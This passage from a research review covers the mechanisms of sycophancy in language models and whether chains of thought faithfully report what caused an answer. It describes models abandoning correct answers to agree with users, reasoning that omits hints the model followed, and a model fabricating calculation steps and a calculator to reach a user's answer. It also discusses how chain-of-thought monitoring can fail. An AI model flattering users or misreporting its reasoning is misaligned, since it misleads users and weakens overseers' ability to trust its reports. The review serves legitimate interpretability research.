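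*Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, or mediator. The researcher leaves the cause in place but gives the mediator the value it would have had without the cause. In the example above, the opinion is the cause and the attention head is the mediator.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used this method on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They began with 2,476 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly without a user's opinion but got wrong when the user added one, such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

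When an opinion in the prompt changes the model's answer, it also changes the letter the model outputs, so some differences between the two runs may come from the change of letter rather than the opinion. To identify these, the researchers wrote a third prompt with no opinion and swapped the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one. The model's output changed here too, but only because the correct answer had a different letter.

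They then patched the last token's residual stream from the original run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. In Llama, patching the swapped-letter run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. Patching the run with the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the end of the prompt several layers before the model selected an answer.

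Patching individual heads revealed two groups. Some heads before layer 17 had a large effect when the prompt contained an opinion, but this poorly predicted their effect when the letters were swapped (the correlation across all the early heads was 0.26). For heads from layer 17 onwards, the correlation was 0.85. The researchers call the first group *opinion heads* and the second *answer retrieval heads*. Probes supported this division. The opinion heads' output strongly indicated the user's wrong answer but not the correct one, while the retrieval heads' output indicated whichever answer the model was about to give.

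The table shows what happened when the researchers patched several opinion heads together or removed a single one. They had chosen only questions that the model, before any intervention, answered sycophantically with the opinion and correctly without it.

| Model | Sycophantic answers after patching | Most accuracy gained with the opinion by removing one head | Most accuracy lost without the opinion by removing one head |
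|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Removing a small set of heads together eliminated most of Llama's sycophancy on these questions, with little loss of accuracy. The signal was spread over more heads in the other two models. These figures depend on how the questions were selected. Llama's answers changed to match at least one of three possible wrong opinions on only 32.8% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly, and the researchers used whichever opinion had shifted its output most.

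Patching and removal also measure different things. Removal sets a head's output to zero, which eliminates every function the head may have, while patching replaces only the part that varies with the opinion. Chen and colleagues therefore used patching to identify the heads that carry the opinion, and removal to test whether a developer could reduce sycophancy this way without losing much accuracy.

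Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same when the model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, when the user objected in a second turn and named another answer, and when the user described an answer without naming it (for example, referring to hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element"). The last result makes it unlikely that the heads only copy a letter or word.

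The opinion heads may carry something like a pointer to the option the user prefers, rather than the answer itself. Copying an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about one-fifth as much as copying a retrieval head's output did. A pointer would have this weaker effect because the option it refers to isn't in the new prompt.

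"Are you sure?" had a different effect because it names no answer. Only four of Llama's top ten heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several of the others carried information about the model's original, correct answer, and the researchers conclude that these heads suppress that answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also examined user disagreement and found middle-layer heads that gave more weight to the words of disagreement just before the model's second answer. Steering those heads made the model reverse its answer less often.

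The name "opinion heads" may be too specific. Chen and colleagues did not test correct opinions or opinions attributed to someone else, so the heads might carry any claim about the answer. If so, removing them could make a model ignore useful corrections as well as mistaken ones.

### Does the opinion override what the model has learned?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, placed the important change later in the network. This paper reports the experiment on users' wrong beliefs that Batista and Griffiths cited. The researchers followed an answer through the layers with the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into scores as if that layer were the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, when the user gave no opinion, the correct answer's score rose relative to the others between about layers 16 and 19. When the user gave an opinion, the score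 of the user's answer rose instead. The researchers describe this as learned knowledge being overridden.

Wang and colleagues also report that, with the opinion present, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. "Prevented" would therefore be more accurate than "overridden", which suggests that the model first settles on the correct answer and then abandons it. Their patching experiment does little to locate the cause, because they patched Llama at its last layer, 32. Replacing the activations there comes close to replacing the output, so sycophancy was almost certain to fall.

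The logit lens detects information only once that information directly favours one answer token over another. A pointer to the user's preferred option could therefore be present from layer 12 but not show up in the lens until the model uses it to select an answer. This limitation helps to reconcile this work with that of Chen and colleagues.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, make the stronger claim that a wrong opinion erases the correct answer. They added a hint to medical exam questions, for example that a board-certified physician thinks the answer is B. The hinted answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, the layers where Chen and colleagues found that answer selection begins in those models.

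The evidence for erasure comes from probes. Joswin and colleagues trained them to predict the correct answer in runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with one. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

A simpler explanation is that the probes may have learned to detect the answer the model is about to give, which is also the correct answer whenever the model is right. Such a probe would be wrong nearly every time a hint changed the model's answer, even if the activations still contained the correct one. To test for erasure, the researchers would need to train new probes on the runs with hints. One of their own examples also counts against erasure. When asked to reason in writing about a diabetic patient, Gemma worked out the correct changes in the patient's urine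 despite the hint, then chose an option that contradicted them.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect the user's error and agree regardless. Across twelve open models, many of the attention heads that distinguished true statements from false ones also distinguished users' correct opinions from their wrong ones. Setting the outputs of these shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

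This is good evidence that the heads help Gemma resist false claims. It is weaker evidence for the title's claim, because it doesn't show that the signal was present in the 28% of cases where the model had agreed. The accuracy check is also uninformative for another model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% both before and after. Guessing would give about the same score on a true-or-false test, so the model had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

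### Sentences that commit a model to agreeing

All these experiments examined short answers. In a reasoning model, each sentence of reasoning becomes part of the text the model continues. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences that make agreement likely in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

The models answered school science questions after the user had revealed a personal stake or uncertainty and then suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko first checked that each model usually answered the question correctly without this pressure. To measure a sentence's importance, he had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. If 16 completions were correct without the sentence and 5 with it, its importance would be 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. A sentence that lowered the share of correct answers by at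 least 0.50 counted as a *sycophantic anchor*.

In one conversation, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, and suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation occur at the edges of tectonic plates. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes, and the model favoured it for the first four sentences. In the fifth, the model mentioned the village and shifted towards the user's suggestion, and the log odds of the correct answer against the user's fell from 5.4 to −2.4.

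In the model Duszenko studied most closely, a version of Llama, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained at least one strong anchor, usually early in the reasoning, compared with 13% of the correct responses. His total of 1,462 sycophantic anchors is puzzling. If they all came from the 101 sycophantic responses, that is an average of about 14 per response, and the share of correct completions would have to recover repeatedly between large drops.

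Probes could distinguish these anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer with 74% to 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But in the Falcon model, when the definition of an anchor included weaker ones, a classifier that used only the sentences' words did better than a probe (76% against 67%). The Falcon probe therefore adds little to what a reader could learn from the text.

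Duszenko also trained probes on the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. These probes scored 55% to 68%, compared with 73% to 78% at the anchor, and he concludes that the prompt does not determine whether the model will agree. The completions partly support this, since the same prompt can lead to either answer. But the prompt probes scored 63% or more in three of the four models, so some prompts probably make agreement more likely than others.

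### Different stages or different answers?

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Wang and colleagues use "late" to mean late in the sequence of layers that produces a single token. Duszenko's anchors come early in a text of many tokens, and the model runs through all its layers for each token. His results are also compatible with the finding that an opinion reaches the end of the prompt. Every prompt he used contained a wrong suggestion, so a probe could not predict the outcome just by detecting one.

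The accounts may therefore describe parts of one process. Opinion heads could bring the user's claim to each new token and make agreeable sentences slightly more likely. Once the model has written such a sentence, both the claim and the sentence would influence later tokens. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it on one of Duszenko's models because that model was built from Llama-3.1-8B. While the model reasons, they could patch the heads that Chen and colleagues identified and check whether fewer anchors appear.

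Removing the attention heads that Chen and colleagues found reduces sycophancy, whereas removing those Pandey found increases it. These results are compatible too. Chen and colleagues found their heads by comparing prompts with and without an opinion, while Pandey compared wrong opinions with correct ones. Chen and colleagues' set may therefore carry the claim, and Pandey's a signal that the claim is false.

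Joswin and colleagues disagree with Pandey about whether the model retains information that the user is wrong. The effect of expertise is also in dispute. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, users who described themselves as beginners or experts had nearly the same effect, with differences of at most 4.4 points in any model. Joswin and colleagues found that a physician's hint changed far more answers than a first-year student's, but they put the hint after the question, whereas Wang and colleagues put the opinion before it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim to the end of the prompt increased sycophancy in all five models it tested, by up to 9.9 points. This result doesn't show that this change in order also makes models more sensitive to differences in expertise.

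The mechanism behind a behaviour can also differ between models, so a result from one model may not apply to another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement about facts with agreement about opinions, and found that Gemma-3-12B represents the two more similarly than Llama-3.1-8B does.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models from four families a passage arguing for a wrong answer. A few attention heads in the middle layers, which they call decision heads, copied whichever answer option they attended to. In a Llama 3 model, restoring only the attention pattern of the most important head raised the correct answer's probability by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring the head's whole output. Earlier heads attended to keywords in the passage and changed the activations of the answer options, which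 influenced the option the decision heads attended to. Chen and colleagues instead traced the opinion to the last token of the prompt.

### What interventions can miss

When a researcher removes one component, others can compensate. Suppose one head adds 2 to the right answer's lead, and a second head adds 1.5 only when the first is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the lead by only 0.5, even though the head normally adds 2. Pandey found that removing the shared heads no longer had a clear effect in models with 70 billion parameters, although other interventions on them did, and attributes this to redundancy. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given whenever removing a component has no clear effect. To support it, researchers would have to find the backup components and show that removing them too changes the behaviour.

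Interventions can also create states that never occur in normal use. Setting a head's output to zero can do this, because the output is rarely exactly zero. Patching uses real values, but it combines a head's output from a run without an opinion in the prompt with the outputs of hundreds of other heads that are still responding to an opinion. Perhaps no prompt would produce that combination, so the network's reaction may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Several of these studies made random changes of a similar size for comparison and found little effect. It is therefore unlikely that any disturbance of that size would have produced the results, but the patched state may still be unnatural.

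More than one circuit (a set of connected components that produces a behaviour) can also fit the same results. If five heads carry an opinion and patching any three of them restores the correct answer, there are ten possible sets of three, so ten research groups could each report a different circuit that passes the same test. Patching every head outside the proposed circuit would show whether the effect can also occur through other heads.

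Even a complete account of the mechanism would not explain why training produced it. Chen and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with its base model, replacing the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)". Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both, but the ten strongest in the instruction-tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. The retrieval heads had hardly changed. This suggests that post-training amplified an existing mechanism, but it does not show which data or rewards were responsible.

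Pandey's comparison of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models shows that the presence of a mechanism can be a poor guide to behaviour. Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5% in Llama 3.3, which has the same base weights but different post-training. Yet of the 72 most important heads for each task, the number shared between tasks fell only from 57 to 51. To find what in the training caused the drop in sycophancy, researchers would have to vary the post-training data and measure both the behaviour and the heads in each resulting model.

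### When would a mechanism show reason-responsiveness?

Finding the heads that carry an opinion doesn't show that the model responded badly, because the opinion may be useful evidence. To show from the inside that an answer is reason-responsive, researchers would need to find a state in the network that meets four conditions:

1. It changes when the support for an answer changes, even if the wording hardly does.
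2. It stays the same when only irrelevant details change.
3. Patching it changes the answer in the way that changing the evidence would.
4. Irrelevant details don't affect the answer by some other route.

In the Orvania example, a researcher could copy a component's output from the passage that names Dorvale as the capital into the one that names Kessim. If the answer switched to "Dorvale", the component might carry the stated fact or something else about the word. To help tell which, the researcher could copy the component's output from the version with extra sentences about Dorvale's football club. If that also produced "Dorvale", the component would be responding to mentions of Dorvale.

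Existing experiments meet only some of these conditions. Sun and colleagues weakened the persuasion by replacing keywords with anonymous terms, but this removed some of the argument's content along with its vocabulary. Keeping the keywords while reversing the claim would separate the effects of vocabulary and content. Sun and colleagues also emphasise that decision heads copy an option and do not weigh evidence. However, an earlier component could weigh the evidence and determine which option the heads copy, so the model as a whole may still respond to reasons.

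Joswin and colleagues' results are harder to classify. The researchers treat physicians' greater influence as a bias, but physicians' opinions on medical questions are better evidence than first-year students'. A reason-responsive model should give them more weight, though perhaps not enough to abandon a well-supported answer. The researchers could tell the model that the physician had answered nine of the last ten questions wrongly, to test whether the internal signal follows reliability or only job titles.

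A model that met all four conditions might still not take anything to be a reason in the sense Graff requires. But meeting them would be better evidence than behaviour alone, because researchers can use patching to examine how the model reached a single answer. In the case with the forged encyclopedia entry, they could measure the output of the heads that carry the user's opinion. If that output were the same as in a prompt with no opinion, the entry would be the likelier cause of "Sydney". The model would then have given a wrong answer by relying on what looked like the better source.

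## Whether a model's stated reasons match the causes

Anyone can read a model's explanation of its answer, while few people can patch its activations. A user can ask for an explanation after the model has answered, or the model can write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Because a model generates each token from the text before it, a chain of thought may have helped cause the answer, but an explanation written afterward can't have.

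*Faithfulness* is how accurately a model's stated reasoning describes what produced its answer. A good justification can be unfaithful. For example, a model might pick Kessim because the question lists it first, but cite the passage about Orvania as its reason. Saying "It was listed first" would be faithful, but it wouldn't justify the answer.

### Explanations written after the answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's explanation of an earlier output is just another output, generated in a new run to suit the user's request. A real explanation of the first output would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations involved. If the model can't access these while it writes, its explanation can't be based on them. Sarkar thinks the same is true when a user asks for an answer and an explanation in a single prompt.

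Sarkar gives the example of two New York lawyers who filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. To check one case, they asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and named databases where they could find it. Sarkar still sees a use for a model's stated reasons, since arguments for and against an answer can help a user evaluate it.

The premise about access is the weak point in his argument. When a transformer explains its answer in the same conversation, its attention heads can draw on activations from earlier tokens, including some that helped produce the answer, so a faithful report is possible in principle. But training may never have taught the model to give one, and evidence from simple arithmetic suggests that this is sometimes the case.

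### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The researchers used an *attribution graph* to find out what the network had done. This is a diagram of the steps between a prompt and one token of the output. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that approximates the neurons' effects with 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The graph shows which features were active for a prompt and how strongly each one affected the others and the output. They removed the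 least important parts of the graph and grouped features with similar meanings.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

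The graph for 36 + 59 had two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. The graph was much the same for the prompt that led to the explanation about carrying.

The explanation was partly right, because the network did combine the last digits, but the explanation left out the estimate and described a carrying step that the graph didn't show. It is also a good justification, since anyone can use the school method to confirm that the answer is 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

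Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Each graph also leaves some of the computation unexplained, so the network could also have done something like carrying.

### The hint experiment

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by planting a cue in the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following procedure:

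1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. The share that does so is the faithfulness rate.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they found that features such as a supposed expert's suggestion changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit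 hints more, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

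How faithfulness is defined matters a great deal. Young scored the reasoning in two ways. The first method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as faithful, and passed the remaining cases to three language models. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than merely mentioning it.

| Hint | Phrase search, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
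|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question gives this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Models almost always disclosed the professor's opinion by the first measure, but only about half the time by the second. A model might mention the professor's opinion but give only other reasons for choosing the same answer. Whether that reasoning is faithful depends on how much we expect the model to disclose.

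Some of the cases may not belong in the calculation. Any change to a prompt can alter an answer, and a model that switches for another reason will sometimes choose the hinted option. The model would then be correct not to cite the hint as its reason. A placebo edit would show how often this happens.

Young also found that a keyword search detected the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He interprets the gap as suppression. But the prompt asked models only to select an option, so a short final answer may omit the hint because it contains no explanation at all. Even so, users who see only the final answer learn much less about its cause.

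### Cues that arrive in other ways

A model that acts as an agent may learn what a user wants from their emails or notes instead of their message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on contested questions, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees. The prompt also included either a direct summary of the user's preferences or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as if the model had looked it up.

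They then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the preference. Among answers that matched the preference, every model stated such a decision less often when it had to infer the preference. Every model also stated it less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

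Matching a preference is weaker evidence of influence than switching to a hinted answer. Each question appeared with each of two opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match half of them. Answers matched the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions where the model took no firm position without the cue, but some matches could still be coincidences.

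### What a missing mention proves

If a hint changed the answer but the model's reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning left out a cause. A reader therefore can't rely on such reasoning to reveal that kind of influence. This matters for *monitoring*, in which a person or another model reads chains of thought to detect unwanted behaviour.

A model that doesn't mention a hint may not have hidden it deliberately, and its reasoning may still have affected the answer. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), an unmentioned hint might lead to an obviously illogical step or bias many steps slightly, and it might matter mainly when the model frames the question or when it weighs the evidence. Resampling the reasoning from different points can distinguish these possibilities. Duszenko used the same method to look for the sentences that commit a model to agreeing.

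Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments often mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A network's computation is spread over very many components, so any readable account has to omit most of it. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted one came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. But when they replaced such reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many of the tests, and up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

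They also generated many responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one in a given number would mention the hint. For one model given the professor hint, the estimate approached 90% for 16 responses. They take this as a sign that a single response is often incomplete. However, if a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its responses to each question, a set of 16 would include a mention about 89% of the time. A user normally reads one response, which at that rate would usually not mention the hint. For hints in hidden data or visual markings, generating more responses made little difference.

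Causal mediation analysis suggests that when a hint affects a model's answer but the model doesn't mention it, part of the effect can pass through the written reasoning. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is C might lead the model to write weak arguments for C, and then to choose C because of those arguments. A reader could learn from the reasoning which arguments led to the answer, but not why the model argued for C.

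Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the model used it. The model may reach an answer independently and mention the professor only when checking that answer.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

A chain of thought can also present steps in the wrong causal order. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not calculate directly. The user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and gotten 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied it by 5 to reach 4.

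According to the attribution graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer, 4, by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer in the prompt, the model consistently changed its working to reach the new one.

The user's answer determined the written steps, although they looked like a calculation that happened to confirm it. Checking the intermediate result might not have exposed this, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76, which rounds to 0.8.

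The researchers compared this with a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model computing the root of 64, and its final answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested. In a third case, the problem again involved the cosine, but the user didn't suggest an answer. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

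These examples show that unfaithful reasoning occurs, but they don't measure how common it is. The graphs also can't explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. In the cosine problem, researchers can identify the user's answer as the part of the input that caused the output, and they can trace much of the mechanism, but they don't know why the model used the answer that way.

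### When a task requires written reasoning

A model that can't do a calculation in a single pass through its layers may have to write the steps down. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring the chain of thought is more reliable in such cases, because deleting or disguising steps that the answer depends on would make the task harder. If a model can reach its answer without writing anything, its chain of thought may be only a rationalisation.

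Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this argument on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For each model they used 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer without a hint. Simple hints gave a wrong answer directly. Complex hints gave a rule for finding one, such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. Here X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which stands for option C.

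One study measured how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it, minus how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always wrote out the calculation.

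This supports the argument, but models may follow complex hints less often than simple ones either because they can't decode them silently or because writing out the steps makes them less inclined to act on the result. The standard for disclosure also differed. For a simple hint, the reasoning had to mention or rely on the supplied answer, while for a complex hint it only had to show the calculation.

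How much a model needs written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. Dhoot and colleagues also tried hints that required multiplying large numbers and finding the remainder after division by 4. Writing out the steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but raised Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. These problems are easier than they look, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Even so, one model may need to write out its steps on a task that another can do without them, so a developer can't assume that monitoring will work equally well on both.

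Models often wrote out their working even when they didn't need to. The researchers conjecture that post-training encourages this habit, and they warn that training against a monitor could remove it. For every combination of model and type of complex hint, the rate of following a hint without disclosing it was at most 30%. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable.

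The training stages of OLMo 3 provide some evidence that training affects whether a model discloses the hints it follows. After fine-tuning on example responses, the model followed simple hints in 19% of runs, and its reasoning often described the conflict between its own calculation and the hinted answer. After DPO, it followed hints in only 15% of runs, but it failed to disclose the hint in 57% of those cases, up from 43%. It tended instead to give a new argument for the hinted answer. A developer who measured only how often the model followed hints would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in disclosure. These results come from one model family, and other training procedures may have different effects.

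### What models can report about themselves

Models can report some facts about their own knowledge. According to Young, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Lindsey and colleagues found a possible basis for one such ability. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features associated with being unable to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. When asked which sport an unknown person called Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a definitive record of him. This wording is misleading because the model had not searched any records, but the reported lack of knowledge fits the mechanism.

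Reporting what an answer depended on seems to be harder. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models to edit an input so that their answer would change. A useful edit is valid, meaning that it changes the answer, and minimal, meaning that it changes no more of the input than necessary. The models usually produced valid edits, but the researchers conclude that these explanations are unreliable. A model can easily make a valid edit that explains little. For example, a model that rejected a loan application could rewrite the whole application as a millionaire's, and the applicant would not learn what had counted against them.

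Explanations can also seem right to people without being faithful. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models were asked to explain their results either by picking out the important parts of the input or by giving an edit that would change the result. The explanations largely agreed with human judgement, but the reasoning they suggested differed from the models' actual reasoning. Asking people whether an explanation is convincing is therefore a poor test of its faithfulness.

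### A test for stated reasons

A stated reason can still be a useful hypothesis about what caused an answer. A stated consideration is a *motivating reason* in a functional sense only if changing it changes the answer in the direction it supports. The sense is functional because it concerns the consideration's role in producing the answer, and it does not settle whether the model has the attitude that Graff requires.

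Suppose a model compares flats on Elm Street and Mill Lane, and in 90% of runs it recommends Elm Street "because it is closer to your office". A researcher changes the distances so that Mill Lane is closer, and the model still recommends Elm Street in 85% of runs. The researcher then restores the original distances but lists Mill Lane first, and the figure falls to 30%. If the 5-point drop persists over enough runs, distance had a small effect in the right direction. The order of the list had a much larger effect, which the model's explanation didn't mention.

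If moving Elm Street further away had made the model recommend it more often, distance would be an input cause but not a motivating reason. The direction of the effect matters because something can cause an outcome without being the reason for it. In Davidson's example, a climber's belief and desire cause his grip to loosen, but he does not act on them.

Sometimes a consideration appears only in the model's reasoning, such as when it recalls that Mill Lane often floods. The researcher can then edit that sentence and let the model continue from there. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a similar method, inserting errors into a chain of thought to see whether later text follows them. It distinguishes this from earlier tests in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short or removed steps to see whether the model needed them. If the model wrote its explanation after the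 answer, editing the explanation can't affect the answer, so the researcher has to change the original prompt.

This test can miss a real reason when another reason is enough to produce the same answer. If Elm Street is also much cheaper, the model may keep recommending it after the distances change, so the researcher should make the rents equal before testing distance.
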